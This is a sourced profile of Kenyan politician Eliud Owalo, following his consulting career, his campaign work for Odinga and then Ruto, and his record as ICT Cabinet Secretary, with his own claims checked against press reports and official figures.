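# Eliud Owalo: from management consultant to Kenya's ICT Cabinet Secretary

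## Who is Eliud Owalo, and what did he do as a management consultant?

Eliud Okech Owalo is a Kenyan economist, management consultant and politician from Asembo in Siaya county, near Lake Victoria. He ran his own consulting firm for two decades before William Ruto, Kenya's president since September 2022, made him minister for information and communications technology (ICT). As of December 2026 he is out of government and campaigning to replace Ruto at the 2027 election. He left his last post, in the president's office, in January 2026 to pursue his own ambitions (Awich, 2026, *Owalo to unveil 2027 political vehicle as he plots bid against Ruto*). At the launch of his People's Prosperity Party (PPP) on 8 July, he said he would run on its ticket if it nominated him (allAfrica, 2026, *Kenya*).

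People Daily's *PROFILE*, an account of what he told MPs in October 2022, and a 2026 profile by Nairobi Leo between them supply most of his career:

- **2001–2022:** managing consultant of Eliud & Associates, his own firm.
- **2012–2013:** head of the presidential campaign secretariat of the Coalition for Reforms and Democracy (CORD), and chief campaign manager for its candidate, Raila Odinga.
- **2019:** losing candidate of the Amani National Congress (ANC) in the by-election for Kibra, a parliamentary seat in Nairobi. He also served as strategic adviser to the ANC's leader, Musalia Mudavadi.
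- **Until 11 October 2022:** deputy secretary general for policy and strategy in Ruto's party, the United Democratic Alliance (UDA).
- **October 2022 – July 2024:** Cabinet Secretary for Information, Communications and the Digital Economy.
- **August 2024 – January 2026:** Deputy Chief of Staff in the president's office, overseeing the delivery of government programmes.

### The political background

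A Cabinet Secretary (CS) heads a Kenyan ministry and cannot be a member of parliament, so a president can pick someone who has never won an election, as Ruto did with Owalo. The president nominates a candidate for the National Assembly to approve, under the constitutional articles cited in the majority leader's motion (Mzalendo, *Approval of Cabinet Secretaries, Secretary to the Cabinet and Attorney General*, 2022). Nominees answer a questionnaire in the *Public Appointments (Parliamentary Approval) Act* (Kenya Law). They then appear before the Committee on Appointments, which the Speaker chairs and which includes the leaders of both sides of the House (Capital FM, *House approves team to conduct approval hearings for Ruto's Cabinet*, 2022). The full House votes on the committee's recommendations. In October 2022 the committee rejected one of Ruto's 22 nominees, Peninah Malonza, but MPs approved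 her anyway (Oruta and Awich, *MPs approve Ruto's Cabinet nominees, overturn Malonza rejection*, 2022).

Three politicians matter to Owalo's story. Raila Odinga, a former prime minister who led the Orange Democratic Movement (ODM), was for years Kenya's main opposition figure. He ran for president for the fifth time in 2022. He had lost the previous two elections to Uhuru Kenyatta, but the two made peace with a public handshake in 2018, and by 2022 Odinga was the candidate of Kenyatta's camp, as GZERO Media's *Kenya's presidential "choice" is 2 flavors of continuity* described. He lost to William Ruto, Kenyatta's deputy, and died in October 2025. Mudavadi, the third, led the ANC into Ruto's coalition, Kenya Kwanza, and became Prime Cabinet Secretary in the new government.

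Kenyan alliances of this kind rarely outlast the election they were made for, partly because a winning candidate needs more than half of all votes and at least a quarter of the vote in 24 of the 47 counties, and no single community is large enough to deliver that. Leaders with regional followings therefore combine before a vote and fall out over the succession afterwards, as Odinga and Mwai Kibaki did after their 2002 alliance and Kenyatta and Ruto did during Kenyatta's second term. Institute for Security Studies' *Kenyan voters need leaders focused on equity and inclusivity* treats such pacts as ways to gain power. Owalo, who has worked in several, told Nyathira (2026), in *Eliud Owalo*, that the real coalitions usually form about six months before polling day. By that standard, his own moves between camps are fairly ordinary.

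One of those moves was particularly risky because Owalo is a Luo, and the mainly Luo counties of Siaya, Kisumu, Homa Bay and Migori (Luo Nyanza) were the Odinga family's base for two generations. Tom Mboya, the other leading Luo politician of the independence years, helped to push Raila Odinga's father, Jaramogi, out of national politics in the 1960s and lost his own hold on Luo politics as a result. Raila took over after his father's death in 1994, and the careers of local politicians who opposed him declined until they backed him. This history comes from Nation's *Man on a mission*, an analysis of Owalo's prospects from his first months as minister. Cabinet posts did not help much either, and ODM leaders complained to the paper that the region had felt no benefit from once having three Cabinet Secretaries at the same time.

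Owalo had some standing of his own there. His family founded the Nomiya Church, an independent African church with more than 350,000 adherents, according to Nation.

### Education and the question of the doctorate

Owalo went to Maseno School and St Mary's School, Yala, and then to Kenyatta University, where he took a BA in economics and business studies. The Standard's *Day 4 of vetting* dates that degree to 1990–1996 and his next degree, an MBA in human resource management from the University of Nairobi, to 2020. He earned the MBA at the end of his consulting career, after 19 years of selling management advice, so it can't have been his training for that work.

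During his tenure, Kenya's ICT Ministry listed Owalo as a fellow of the Institute of Human Resource Management and a member of the Professional Trainers' Association of Kenya. He had also sat on the council of the Kenya School of Government, which trains public servants.

It is unclear whether Owalo finished his PhD. The Standard reports that he started it, in strategic management at the University of Nairobi, in 2021. He was still a candidate in January 2023, according to The Star's *Inside CS Eliud Owalo's distinguished career* (2023). In an interview that The Star published on 29 September 2026 and that Ghanamma's *Owalo* (2026) reprints, he listed the places where he had studied, ending with the University of Nairobi, "for my masters and PhD in strategic management". A listener would probably take that to mean he has the degree, but he could also have said it with the thesis unfinished,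 and he gave no date of award.

Press profiles disagree on whether Owalo has completed his doctorate. The Kenya Times (2025) stated that he holds it, while Nairobi Leo, writing after his resignation in January 2026, reported that he was still pursuing it. Five years is a normal length for a PhD, so he may have completed it between that profile and the interview. But without a graduation record or a statement from the university, the award is unconfirmed, and the evidence supports only calling him a "doctoral candidate".

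### Eliud & Associates

Owalo told the Committee on Appointments that he had been managing consultant of Eliud & Associates since it opened on 6 February 2001. He kept the position until he became a minister, so he was still at the firm during the 2013 campaign, the Kibra by-election and his time in the UDA post. The firm advised organisations on planning, restructuring, pay, recruitment, training, market surveys and feasibility studies. Most of the clients he has named are ministries, state corporations and county governments.

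Owalo called strategic planning his main strength. UNECA's *National Strategic Plan* describes it as a disciplined effort to settle what an organisation does and why. The resulting plan usually covers about five years and sets out the organisation's purpose, its few main priorities, what they will cost and how it will judge whether it has succeeded. Owalo says he wrote plans for several bodies, including the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics (KNBS), the state agency that produces the country's official figures.

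A job evaluation is narrower. The consultant compares an organisation's posts, regardless of who holds them, by the skill, responsibility and effort each demands, and sorts them into grades. The employer then sets a pay band for each grade, so that two people doing work of equal weight in different departments should receive similar pay. Owalo lists the Kenya National Highways Authority (KeNHA), which looks after the trunk roads, as a client for a job evaluation and an analysis of staff workloads.

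Owalo says he did a skills audit for the county government of Siaya, his home county. In a skills audit, the consultant compares the skills each post requires with those the staff have and reports the gaps, which the employer can then fill by training, moving or hiring people. Kenya's county governments date only from 2013, so he must have done this job in the second half of his consulting career.

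Owalo told the MPs that his clients also included the ministries of lands, environment, labour (twice), heritage and cooperative development, and the authorities that run the country's ports and airports. The Star added the Lake Region Economic Bloc, a grouping of counties in the west, and Mumias Sugar, as well as recruitment work for the National Hospital Insurance Fund and customer surveys for the electricity generator KenGen. He told the MPs that his plan for the Competition Authority had prepared him for an ICT industry with monopolistic tendencies. In People Daily's *Eliud Owalo credits Raila Odinga for launching his political career*, he says another assignment, a plan for the Prime Minister's office, brought him to Odinga's notice.

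### How much of this can be confirmed

Very little of Owalo's client list has support from anyone but him. The Star drew its account, including the claim that he had designed more than 50 strategic plans, from his CV. People Daily reported his testimony. The ministry he headed published his biography on its website. When the technology press introduced him to readers in September 2022, it relied on his LinkedIn page and his firm's publicity. The agreement between these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all originate with Owalo.

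Two of the claims can be set against documents from the clients. The first is the KNBS plan. The Kenya National Bureau of Statistics' *2018-2022 Strategic Plan* is a fair specimen of what such a consultant produces. It opens with the bureau's legal mandate and its place in larger schemes, from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals down to Kenya's own development agenda. A long review of the bureau's situation follows, from page 6 to page 30, covering the gaps left by the previous plan, strengths and weaknesses, outside pressures, risks, and what each group of stakeholders expects. The strategy proper takes only five pages. It has five themes:

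- producing good statistics
- strengthening the national statistical system
- building staff capacity
- raising and managing money
- improving the bureau's image

After that come chapters on staffing, funding and monitoring, and a table for putting the plan into effect.

In the foreword and preface, the bureau's chairman, Peter Kiguta, and its director general, Zachary Mwangi, credit the board, the staff and "key stakeholders", but mention no consultant. This doesn't confirm Owalo's involvement, but it is only weak evidence against it, because public bodies have little reason to advertise that they paid an outsider to help with their thinking, and Owalo has not said which of the bureau's plans was his.

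The evidence for Owalo's KeNHA claim is slightly stronger. In a tender notice from late 2011, KeNHA (2011) invited experienced consultants to express interest in developing its strategic plan for 2013–2017. The authority was therefore looking for outside help with this kind of work when Owalo was offering it, but the notice doesn't show who won the contract. Another firm, ACAL Consulting, takes credit for the 2023–2028 plan in *Setting the Strategy for Kenya National Highways Authority*, so any KeNHA plan by Owalo would have to be an earlier one. His claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

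More than 50 plans over 21 years is two or three a year, which a small firm could manage. The description of those plans is harder to accept. According to The Star, Owalo aligned them with the 2010 constitution, the Sustainable Development Goals and several other frameworks. Yet the plan he singled out for MPs, which he said was voted the best of any ministry's at the time, was written for the Ministry of Justice in 2008. That was two years before the constitution and seven before the UN adopted the goals. Most likely, his CV describes all his plans in terms that fit only the later ones. The count could still be accurate, but this is a reason not to read the CV too literally.

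Parliament's approval doesn't settle the matter either. The Standard reported that the committee found Owalo had the abilities, qualifications and experience for the ICT post, but the committee used almost the same words about the nominees for health and agriculture. The wording seems to be standard, so it is little evidence of whether anyone checked with his clients.

Owalo declared a net worth of Sh650 million to the committee, over $5 million at the time, and Nation attributed the fortune to the consultancy. The figure is also self-reported, but if the attribution is right, the firm must have had a substantial amount of paying work.

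### An outsider at the ICT ministry

None of this work had much to do with technology, as the trade press noted. "Most people in the ICT industry in Kenya had never heard of him," wrote CIO Africa's *This Man Eliud Owalo*, under a headline about whether he would be a hit or a miss. Matinde (2022), in *Kenya names new ICT Cabinet Secretary*, called him a new entrant to the field and said he had a background in legal and economic consultancy, though nothing in his published CV involves law.

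Owalo's predecessor, Joe Mucheru, was minister from 2015 to 2022. He had a degree in economics and computer science, had co-founded the internet company Wananchi Online in 1999, and had later become Google's first employee in sub-Saharan Africa. Like Mucheru, Owalo came from outside elected politics, but his experience was in advising ministries and state corporations rather than working in the technology industry.

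CIO Africa was more curious about the choice than hostile to it. It judged Owalo "more of a decision-maker than a techie" and supposed that Ruto had wanted a strategist. It also asked whether he could fill a gap that had existed since Bitange Ndemo, a former permanent secretary, left the ministry years earlier. Mucheru's whole term fell within that gap, so the magazine evidently did not think a career in technology was enough to make a successful minister. The problems it expected Owalo to face were largely political, including a disputed bill to regulate ICT practitioners and a computer misuse law that many organisations had criticised.

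## How did he go from running Odinga's campaign to working for Ruto?

Owalo entered politics in 2012 through Friends of Raila (FORA), one of several lobby groups backing Odinga's coming presidential bid. *Former Raila's aide Owalo, man to beat in Kibra by-election* (Rizack, 2019) describes him as a co-founder and the group's secretary-general. Capital FM (2012) reported that when Odinga made the MP Gitobu Imanyara FORA's deputy patron that June, Owalo said the Meru region could bring in "slightly over one million votes". FORA's national target was 10 million.

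In a February 2026 interview, Owalo gave a different starting point. He said he wrote a strategic plan for the Prime Minister's office, and Odinga then asked him to run the campaign. The two accounts are compatible. Owalo was not Odinga's first choice as campaign manager, however. Capital FM's *Raila fires up his election machinery* reported that Odinga gave the job in March 2012 to James Ongwae, a former permanent secretary with more than 30 years in government. Owalo had taken over by February 2013.

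He says his one condition was direct access to Odinga. "I was not going to work for people around him", he told the interviewer, according to People Daily. Most of his difficulties over the next two years were with those people.

### The 2013 campaign

Owalo was head of the Raila Odinga Presidential Campaign Secretariat and chief campaign manager. The secretariat was Odinga's own office, separate from the headquarters of ODM and the other CORD parties. It had directors for political affairs, communications and alliances, all nominally under Owalo.

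But CORD's leaders reorganised the office twice in the last weeks of the race. In January 2013 they brought in people from the partner parties. On 8 February, 24 days before the vote, they put the roads minister, Franklin Bett, at the head of a national campaign committee, with Gideon Ndambuki as co-chair. Capital FM's *CORD restructures its campaign secretariat* (2013) described the committee's job as coordinating all presidential campaigning at Owalo's secretariat and the parties' own secretariats. Owalo kept his titles, but he now had two politicians above him. His new deputy came from the team of Kalonzo Musyoka, Odinga's running mate.

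Kenyatta won on 4 March with 6,173,433 votes, 50.5% of the valid total. Odinga had 5,340,546, or 43.7%, and lost his challenge in the Supreme Court. His total was little more than half of FORA's target of 10 million, which was hardly a serious target because it would have required more than four-fifths of all valid votes.

Some of the campaign's harshest critics had worked on it, including Ngunjiri Wambugu, the secretariat's political affairs director. He recalled that the Kenyatta team registered its voters door to door and had separate messages for core, swing and opposition voters. Wambugu (2016), in *How business as usual was ODM's undoing at 2013 polls*, blamed ODM's defeat on people who assumed they knew how to run a campaign because they had done it before. That criticism fits the party's veterans better than Owalo, who was new to national politics, although a campaign manager who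 couldn't overrule them must share some of the blame.

A secretariat official quoted in Mnyika's *Dis-CORD?* (2014) said that a leader who went to campaign for two days in Vihiga, which CORD considered a battleground county, got 50 T-shirts to hand out. After the election, the official said, colleagues found warehouses in Nairobi full of campaign goods. Some in the coalition thought this too incompetent to be accidental and suspected Owalo and Caroli Omondi, Odinga's chief of staff, of sabotage. Mnyika gives no direct evidence of sabotage, and bad distribution would also explain the full warehouses. He was also writing during a factional fight in which Odinga's rivals had an interest in discrediting his aides.

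### The Sh94 million for polling agents

A more specific accusation concerned polling agents, who watch the voting and the count for a candidate at each polling station. Without them, a campaign that disputes a result, as Odinga's did, has little evidence of its own.

Owalo said that two weeks before the election, Odinga had released Sh94 million directly to Omondi to pay more than 20,000 agents, most of whom were still waiting for their money. He said a separate unit under Omondi had taken over the agents from the main campaign, and that he himself had never managed campaign funds. Omondi called this "nonsense" and asked, "Was he Mr Odinga's campaign manager or not?" He would say no more to the paper. Nation's *Raila Odinga's ex-allies spill the beans* reports the exchange but dates it only to a Monday. The article's number in the paper's archive is higher than those of its March 2014 stories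 about Owalo, so the row probably took place later in 2014, more than a year after the election.

Omondi had a point, because a campaign manager would normally answer for something as important as the agents, but his question did not address who had received the money. In February 2026, when Omondi was an MP, The Star (2026) reported his claim to have spent Sh600–700 million of his own money on the 2013 campaign, including Sh90 million for agents, all of it "documented". His claim to have paid agents gives Owalo some support, but it conflicts with Owalo's account of whose money it was and, perhaps, of whether the agents got it. Even that is uncertain, because Omondi was talking about the agents of ODM's candidates, who may have been different people from Odinga's agents, though his documents might settle the matter.

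Money was only part of the problem. Owalo put the number of polling stations at more than 31,000, so on his rough figures about a third would have had no agent even if every agent had been paid on time. One of Mnyika's sources said the campaign had appointed no agents in areas it did not regard as CORD strongholds.

### The break with Odinga

Owalo stayed with Odinga after the defeat, organising his events at home and abroad. In July 2013 the police summoned him over an alleged plot to destabilise Kenyatta's new government (Nation, *CID summons former Raila aide Eliud Owalo*). A website had accused him of recruiting university students for a mass demonstration. He called the summons political intimidation (Capital FM, 2013).

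His more serious trouble was inside ODM. On 4 March 2014, a year to the day after the election, he resigned as head of CORD's secretariat, blaming "unwarranted attacks" by Jakoyo Midiwo, an MP who was Odinga's cousin and ODM's chief whip. He also complained of two years of backstabbing by others around Odinga, according to Nation's *Raila aide Eliud Owalo withdraws from Cord*. Midiwo responded by blaming Owalo for CORD's failure in 2013. He asked in Capital FM's *Raila's aide Owalo quits CORD*, "Who brought Owalo… where did he even come from".

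Within days Owalo told the Sunday Nation that he had talked to Odinga and was coming back. According to Nation's *New man to take over Owalo's job*, Odinga's office contradicted him on 9 March. It said that Odinga had accepted the resignation and chosen a replacement, and that Owalo had no role in either the ODM or the CORD secretariat but was welcome to remain a member.

Rizack wrote that Odinga had trusted Owalo more than many others partly because Owalo seemed to have no political ambitions. That impression ended when Owalo sought ODM's 2017 ticket in Kibra, the constituency Odinga had once represented. In September 2016 he warned Hassan Joho, Odinga's deputy in the party, not to endorse parliamentary candidates in Nairobi. That December he wrote to the party about "verifiable reports" of a plan to impose Odinga's daughter Rosemary on the constituency. Olick and Mwangi pointed out in *Eliud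 Owalo accuses Raila of imposing Rosemary Odinga on Kibra* that she had not formally declared an interest, and her spokesman would not comment. She did compete for the seat for a time before dropping out for health reasons, so Owalo was right to see her as a rival. It remains unclear whether her father meant to give her the ticket, because she withdrew before that could be tested.

The sitting MP, Ken Okoth, won the primary with 7,712 votes to Owalo's 2,299 and a third candidate's 1,288, according to Nairobi News' *Something curious happened day after Eliud Owalo prayed for Raila loss*. Owalo had found his own name missing from the party register, and he said that some ballot boxes had gone to another constituency. Party officials may have mismanaged the vote, but the irregularities he described would have to be very large to explain a loss of more than three to one.

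He blamed Odinga all the same. "I squarely blame Raila", he said in a statement quoted by The Star, claiming to have information that Odinga had decided to block him. He predicted that Odinga would lose to Kenyatta in August and added a Swahili saying that people face the consequences of their deeds in this world.

Owalo now remembers the quarrel as milder. In the February 2026 interview, he said it "had nothing to do with my being head of the presidential campaign". He said Odinga had tacitly approved his run in Kibra and then preferred someone else, which he called "political deceit". He also said he had never attacked Odinga in public, according to People Daily's *Owalo opens up on his fallout with Raila Odinga* (2026). The 2017 statement shows that he had.

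The rest of his account is partly right. His 2014 letter was aimed at Midiwo, and he did not openly attack Odinga until the Kibra contest. But by then he had already lost his place in Odinga's office, at a time when CORD politicians were blaming him for the missing agents of 2013. The campaign therefore had something to do with the separation, even if Odinga never held it against him personally. The two men were later on better terms, and Owalo served as Odinga's deputy when Odinga was patron of the football club Gor Mahia.

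### Kibra again, for the ANC

Owalo remained an ODM member for two more years. He left in August 2019, after Ken Okoth's death had opened the Kibra seat, and told the party that his "political ideology, convictions and belief" no longer matched its own. The Star's *ANC unveils former Raila aide Owalo as its candidate for Kibra seat* (2019) dates the resignation to 23 August, while K24 TV gives 13 August. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, because The Star said when it first reported his resignation letter that it was dated Tuesday. 13 August was a Tuesday, and 23 August was a Friday.

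Mudavadi presented Owalo as the ANC's candidate on 28 August, 15 days after Owalo left ODM. Owalo may well have been disillusioned with ODM's ideology, but he could have left at any time since 2017, and the vacancy better explains when he left.

Rizack's headline called him the man to beat. At the by-election on 7 November he came third:

| Candidate | Party | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Imran Okoth, Ken Okoth's brother | ODM | over 24,000 |
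| McDonald Mariga, a former international footballer | Jubilee | 11,230 |
| Eliud Owalo | ANC | slightly over 5,000 |

The figures are from Capital FM's *Ex-Raila strategist quits Mudavadi's ANC a year after Kibra mini-poll defeat*.

During that campaign there were rumours that Ruto, then deputy president, had put Owalo into the race to take votes from ODM, and that Owalo would withdraw in favour of Mariga. Owalo denied both at a rally in September 2019. He said he had stood with Odinga and then with Mudavadi, both honest men, and asked whether people thought he would now "strike a political deal with a thief". K24 TV quoted him as saying that nobody would ever hear that he had made a deal with Ruto. He also said he did not need anyone's money because he had enough of his own.

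### Joining Ruto

He made the deal a year later. On 14 August 2020 Owalo left the ANC, saying he wanted to give Mudavadi room to plan his own 2022 presidential campaign. The party's secretary general, Barrack Muluka, had resigned two days earlier and given much the same reason. On 14 September Ruto hosted Owalo at his house in Karen, a Nairobi suburb. Ruto said hundreds of other leaders were there too.

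Ruto was then building his campaign around "hustlers", ordinary Kenyans working their way up without family connections, and Owalo adopted the language. In the statement reported in *Hustler all the way! Eliud Owalo joins DP Ruto team* (Agutu, 2020), he objected to two or three families rotating the country's leadership among themselves. He also opposed the constitutional changes that Kenyatta and Odinga were promoting, arguing that Kenya's problem was a failure to enforce its existing constitution.

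These were coherent reasons for opposing Kenyatta and Odinga, both sons of independence leaders and by then allies, but they don't explain why he had changed his mind about Ruto. A year earlier he had questioned Ruto's honesty, and in his statement he said only that he had made a "contextual analysis" of the likely candidates. In January 2024 he described Ruto as the "agent of change" who could move Kenya away from tribal politics, and said he had not joined him hoping for a job, according to The Star's *Why I chose to work with Ruto over Raila ahead of 2022* (2024).

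Owalo also had obvious practical reasons to switch, whatever his convictions. He had lost twice in Kibra and had no future in ODM while Odinga led it. Ruto needed Luo allies and had few, so a newcomer with campaign experience could expect a much bigger role with him than in a party full of Odinga loyalists.

### Did he join in 2019 or 2020?

Since leaving government, Owalo has dated the start of this relationship a year earlier. In January 2026 he told journalists that he had worked closely with Ruto since 2019, as reported by Otiso (2026), in *Former CS's political endgame hard to decipher, pundits say*. In April, while denying that his presidential bid was secretly Ruto's project, he said he had chosen to support Ruto in 2019 and "came out and made it public" at the time, according to Kisia (2026), in *I am not Ruto's project, Owalo dismisses allegations*.

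The evidence from the time is clearly against this. Owalo's statement of 14 September 2020 said that he was joining Ruto's movement "with effect from today", and he also gave the year as 2020 in the January 2024 interview. The Standard reported that Ruto said in January 2023 that Owalo had won his trust after two years of working together, which also fits 2020 much better.

The wrong date appeared before Owalo's 2026 interviews. Wanyama (2023) wrote in a very favourable article, *Will Owalo win over Nyanza?*, that Owalo openly declared for Ruto in July 2019. But Owalo was still a member of ODM that month, and two months later he was calling Ruto a thief.

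Owalo has probably just misremembered the date. The earlier date does not help him, because if he had been working with Ruto in 2019, the rumours in Kibra were at least partly true and his denial at the rally was false. He could have had private contacts with Ruto before September 2020, but the record contradicts his claim that he made his decision public in 2019.

### The 2022 campaign in Luo Nyanza

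Owalo soon became Ruto's main organiser in Odinga's home region. He launched a campaign coordinating team in Homa Bay and told voters that they owed Ruto a "political debt", Nairobi News reported. Ruto had backed Odinga in the disputed 2007 election, after which Odinga became prime minister, and Owalo argued that the region should back Ruto in return in 2022.

At a funeral in Rarieda the year before the vote, Owalo disputed the belief that Kenyatta's support would carry Odinga to victory. According to Nairobi News' *Owalo rallies Nyanza region towards DP Ruto*, he reminded mourners that Daniel arap Moi had controlled the state in 2002 and still failed to pass the presidency to his chosen successor, Kenyatta himself. The Standard reports that Owalo also helped write an economic plan for Nyanza and got Ruto to sign it.

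By early 2022 he was UDA's deputy secretary general for strategy, and Kenyans.co.ke's *Inside Powerful Secretariats Running Raila, Ruto Presidential Campaigns* listed him in Ruto's campaign secretariat. He also sat on the campaign's steering council. His position was less senior than his one under Odinga, but he was now a party official responsible for a region.

How much he achieved there is disputed. A 2022 profile in People Daily said he led Ruto's Nyanza campaign "almost single-handedly", and when he declared for the presidency in January 2026, he told worshippers, "I brought (President) Ruto to Nyanza", according to Nation's *Eliud Owalo quits State job to contest for presidency in 2027* (2026). But Nation named three other men who did the same work for Ruto in the region, among them Okoth Obado, the former governor of Migori. Even Wanyama acknowledged that hostile crowds met Ruto in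 Kisumu during the campaign.

In Homa Bay, where Owalo had set up that campaign team, Ruto received 3,487 votes, or 0.86%, against 98.44% for Odinga, according to Equal Politics' *Homa Bay Presidential Election Results 2022* (2022). Because Ruto's entire share was under 1%, he cannot have improved by as much as one percentage point on the share that Kenyatta, Odinga's main rival in 2013, won there that year, and Owalo's work there cannot have added more than that.

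Ruto did better in Migori, where he took 52,619 votes, or 15.07% of the total, according to Equal Politics' *Migori Presidential Election Results 2022* (2022). But even a large gain on Kenyatta's 2013 share there would be weak evidence of Owalo's influence. Many of Ruto's votes could have come from the constituencies of Kuria East and Kuria West, where most people are not Luo. An analysis published by Nation excludes both from its count of the Luo vote. Other voters may have followed Obado, who had run the county.

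More generally, the two elections are hard to compare because Odinga faced Kenyatta in 2013 and Ruto in 2022, and by 2022 Kenyatta was backing Odinga. A change in the vote between those years would reflect these differences as well as any organiser's work.

Ruto won nationally with 50.49% of the vote, about 70,000 votes more than the half he needed to avoid a runoff. He received 56,106 votes in Homa Bay and Migori combined, so he would still have avoided a runoff if all those voters had chosen Odinga.

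## What did he do as ICT Cabinet Secretary?

Ruto nominated Owalo on 27 September 2022, and the Committee on Appointments questioned him on 21 October. Four days later the majority leader, Kimani Ichung'wah, gave notice of a motion to approve him along with almost all the other nominees. According to Mzalendo's transcript of the sitting, opposition MPs had objected to two nominees, Aisha Jumwa and Mithika Linturi, in a minority report, but not to Owalo. The House then approved him.

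His most awkward exchange with the committee was about trees. He had declared Sh160 million, about a quarter of his wealth, in commercial trees on more than 200 acres in Siaya. Ichung'wah calculated that this meant about 10,000 trees an acre, or less than half a square metre for each tree, and said they could not fit. According to Thiongo's *Eliud Owalo proposes radical steps to revamp State corporations* (2022), Owalo replied that the numbers were his property manager's estimates and promised to check them. Most of his remaining wealth was in land, two houses and an unfinished hotel, according to Citizen Digital's *ICT CS nominee Eliud Owalo reveals Ksh.645 million net worth* (2022).

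### What he promised MPs

Owalo promised internet coverage for the whole country. Thiongo reported that he planned to provide it with a 100 km fibre network. When Ruto nominated Owalo, Matinde had reported that the government's target was 100,000 km in five years, so either Owalo or Thiongo left out the word "thousand".

He also promised to revive two struggling state corporations. Ichung'wah said the Postal Corporation (Posta) left its staff unpaid for months and earned too little from the properties it leased out. Owalo said he would find private partners to redevelop the properties instead of selling them. For the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation (KBC), he proposed new equipment and a rebranding, possibly under its old name, Voice of Kenya. Naisula Lesuuda, an MP who had worked there, objected that KBC had rebranded many times and still had the same problems. Owalo then offered a pay review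 and a job evaluation, services he had provided as a consultant.

He was more cautious about Telkom Kenya. The Treasury had just paid Sh6.09 billion for the 60% of the phone company it did not own, and MPs wanted to know whether more state takeovers would follow. Owalo said government should make business easier and not compete with it, but that Telkom owned strategically important infrastructure.

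### Fibre, Wi-Fi and digital hubs

On 30 July 2024, after leaving the ministry, Owalo posted a list of 14 achievements, according to The Star's *Ex-CS Owalo lists achievements as he exits ICT Ministry* (2024). Some can be compared with targets he announced in office. A report by Deol gives his targets for fibre and for digital hubs, which are local centres with computers and internet access, and Nation's *Weak, slow or dead* gives his Wi-Fi targets.

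| | Target | Owalo's figure, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic cable | 100,000 km by 2027 | 10,219 km |
| Public Wi-Fi hotspots | 5,000 by the end of 2023, 25,000 by the end of 2027 | 1,360 |
| Digital hubs | 1,450 | 274 |

He had been in office for about a third of the five years, and a tenth of the fibre had been laid. At that rate, Kenya would have had about 30,000 km by 2027. He changed the method, running cable along Kenya Power's electricity lines instead of digging trenches, and said this should eventually bring fibre to all 74,000 of the company's transformers. In January 2024 his ministry also announced that it would bring in private firms to complete the national fibre backbone, according to Freedom House. The pace seems to have picked up afterwards, though the evidence is again Owalo's own figure. In 2025, by then Deputy Chief of Staff, he put the total at more than 20,000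 km, according to The Standard's *20,000km fiber laid as Kenya targets 100,000km network*.

The Wi-Fi hotspot count has better support. ICT Authority (2024), a presentation by the state agency responsible for the hotspots, reported 1,370 in April 2024, plus more than 3,000 installed by private companies. The programme had grown from 17 hotspots in early 2023 but was still far short of the 5,000 Owalo had promised by the end of 2023.

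Many of the hotspots soon stopped working. Nation visited sites around the country in April 2024 and found that the hotspot at Diani, which Owalo had launched the previous August, had failed within about two months. Two in Mombasa had been out of service for more than six months. In Kericho, someone had stolen the equipment and nobody had replaced it. At Ol Jabet market, women traders who had bought smartphones after the launch went back to basic phones when the connection disappeared.

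The reporters also found working hotspots, including four in Siaya and one at a market in Nakuru, where traders used it to sell produce. Owalo had said that his ministry monitored the sites and that young people who used to idle at bus stops now gathered near the Wi-Fi. That may have been true in some places, but his exit list counted the hotspots established, not how many still worked. In October 2025, when the total was about 1,700, MPs also raised fears that many had stalled or gone offline, according to Awich (2025), in *MPs query 1,729 public Wi-Fi hotspots, doubt their sustainability*.

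Owalo claimed that the digital hubs programme had distributed 16,804 devices, trained 516,505 young people and created 152,711 digital jobs. He had spoken of at least 1.5 million digital jobs, so even by his own count he delivered about a tenth of them. One hub, at the Eldoret National Polytechnic, had received 100 computers, and its principal told Nation that some young people there were already earning money online.

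MPs heard in 2026 that many other hubs stood idle months or years after builders had finished them, according to Radio Generation's *Empty digital hubs raise concern as youth wait for access*. Under the original plan, a constituency development fund would pay for the buildings and the ICT ministry would equip them. Owalo's list implies that all of his 274 hubs had received devices. If so, the idle hubs would mostly be outside his count. But he had set the target at 1,450 hubs, and his ministry was responsible for equipping them.

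His weakest results were at the state corporations. He said he had "commenced" turning Posta into an e-commerce and logistics business, and he credited himself with 1,018 audio-visual productions under a KBC studio programme. Neither claim concerns the losses and unpaid wages that MPs had asked about. The Star's account of his list does not mention Telkom.

### Did he take online services from 350 to 22,000?

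Owalo's best-known claim is about eCitizen, which Kenyans use to apply and pay for government services. In the September 2026 interview that Ghanamma reprinted, he said, "I digitalised 22,000 government services from 350 as CS ICT". He said this had raised daily revenue from Sh60 million to Sh1 billion.

The starting figure is about right. The Star's *We've fully digitised 5,084 government services* (2023) reports that he gave the same one in July 2023, and a columnist in The Standard's *Digital services launch presents a fresh performance lens for Kenya Kwanza* recalled 391 services that January. The end figures are wrong for his time in office. The press reported the later totals as officials announced them: Nyambura (2023), in *President Ruto unveils revamped E-Citizen portal*, The Star's *e-Citizen revenue collection hits a record Sh900m per day, PS says* (2023), Citizen Digital's *Gov’t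 targets Ksh.1B eCitizen daily revenue by increasing subscribers to 30M* (2024), Kisia (2024), in *PS Bitok*, Nation and The Standard's *State*.

| Date | Services | Daily revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry takes over | 350 | Sh60 million | The Star; Kisia for revenue |
| June 2023, relaunch | 5,084 | | Nyambura |
| December 2023 | over 14,000 | about Sh900 million on a record day | The Star |
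| May 2024 | over 16,000 | Sh700 million | Citizen Digital |
| July 2024, Owalo's exit list | 17,668 | | The Star |
| November 2024 | about 18,000 | Sh900 million to Sh1 billion | Kisia |
| Late 2024 | 22,515 | Sh900 million | Nation |
| Late 2025 | 22,510 | | The Standard |

Owalo's own exit list therefore differs from his claim by more than 4,000 services. Two months before he left, daily takings of Sh1 billion were still a target for that December. The platform did grow from 350 services to more than 17,000 while he was minister, and average daily takings rose to about Sh700 million.

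In his exit list, he compared the 17,668 services with a target of 5,000 in five years. But at the relaunch on 30 June 2023 he had said, "We promised to digitalize 5,000 Government services by June 30, 2023". He met that target, but the five-year version makes the margin look much larger. He also said at the relaunch that his ministry expected to put all remaining services online by 31 December.

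It is difficult to say whether he met that deadline, because the count depends on what is considered a service. In July 2023 Owalo said the ministry had identified 9,362 government services in total. Five months later there were over 14,000 on the platform. Pesaflow, a company that works on eCitizen, explained in *A little insight into the 20,000 services* (2025) that each item a citizen can pay for is a separate service, so applications for a 34-page passport and a 50-page passport count as two. This is a sensible way to track payments, but the resulting count overstates how much of the government is online.

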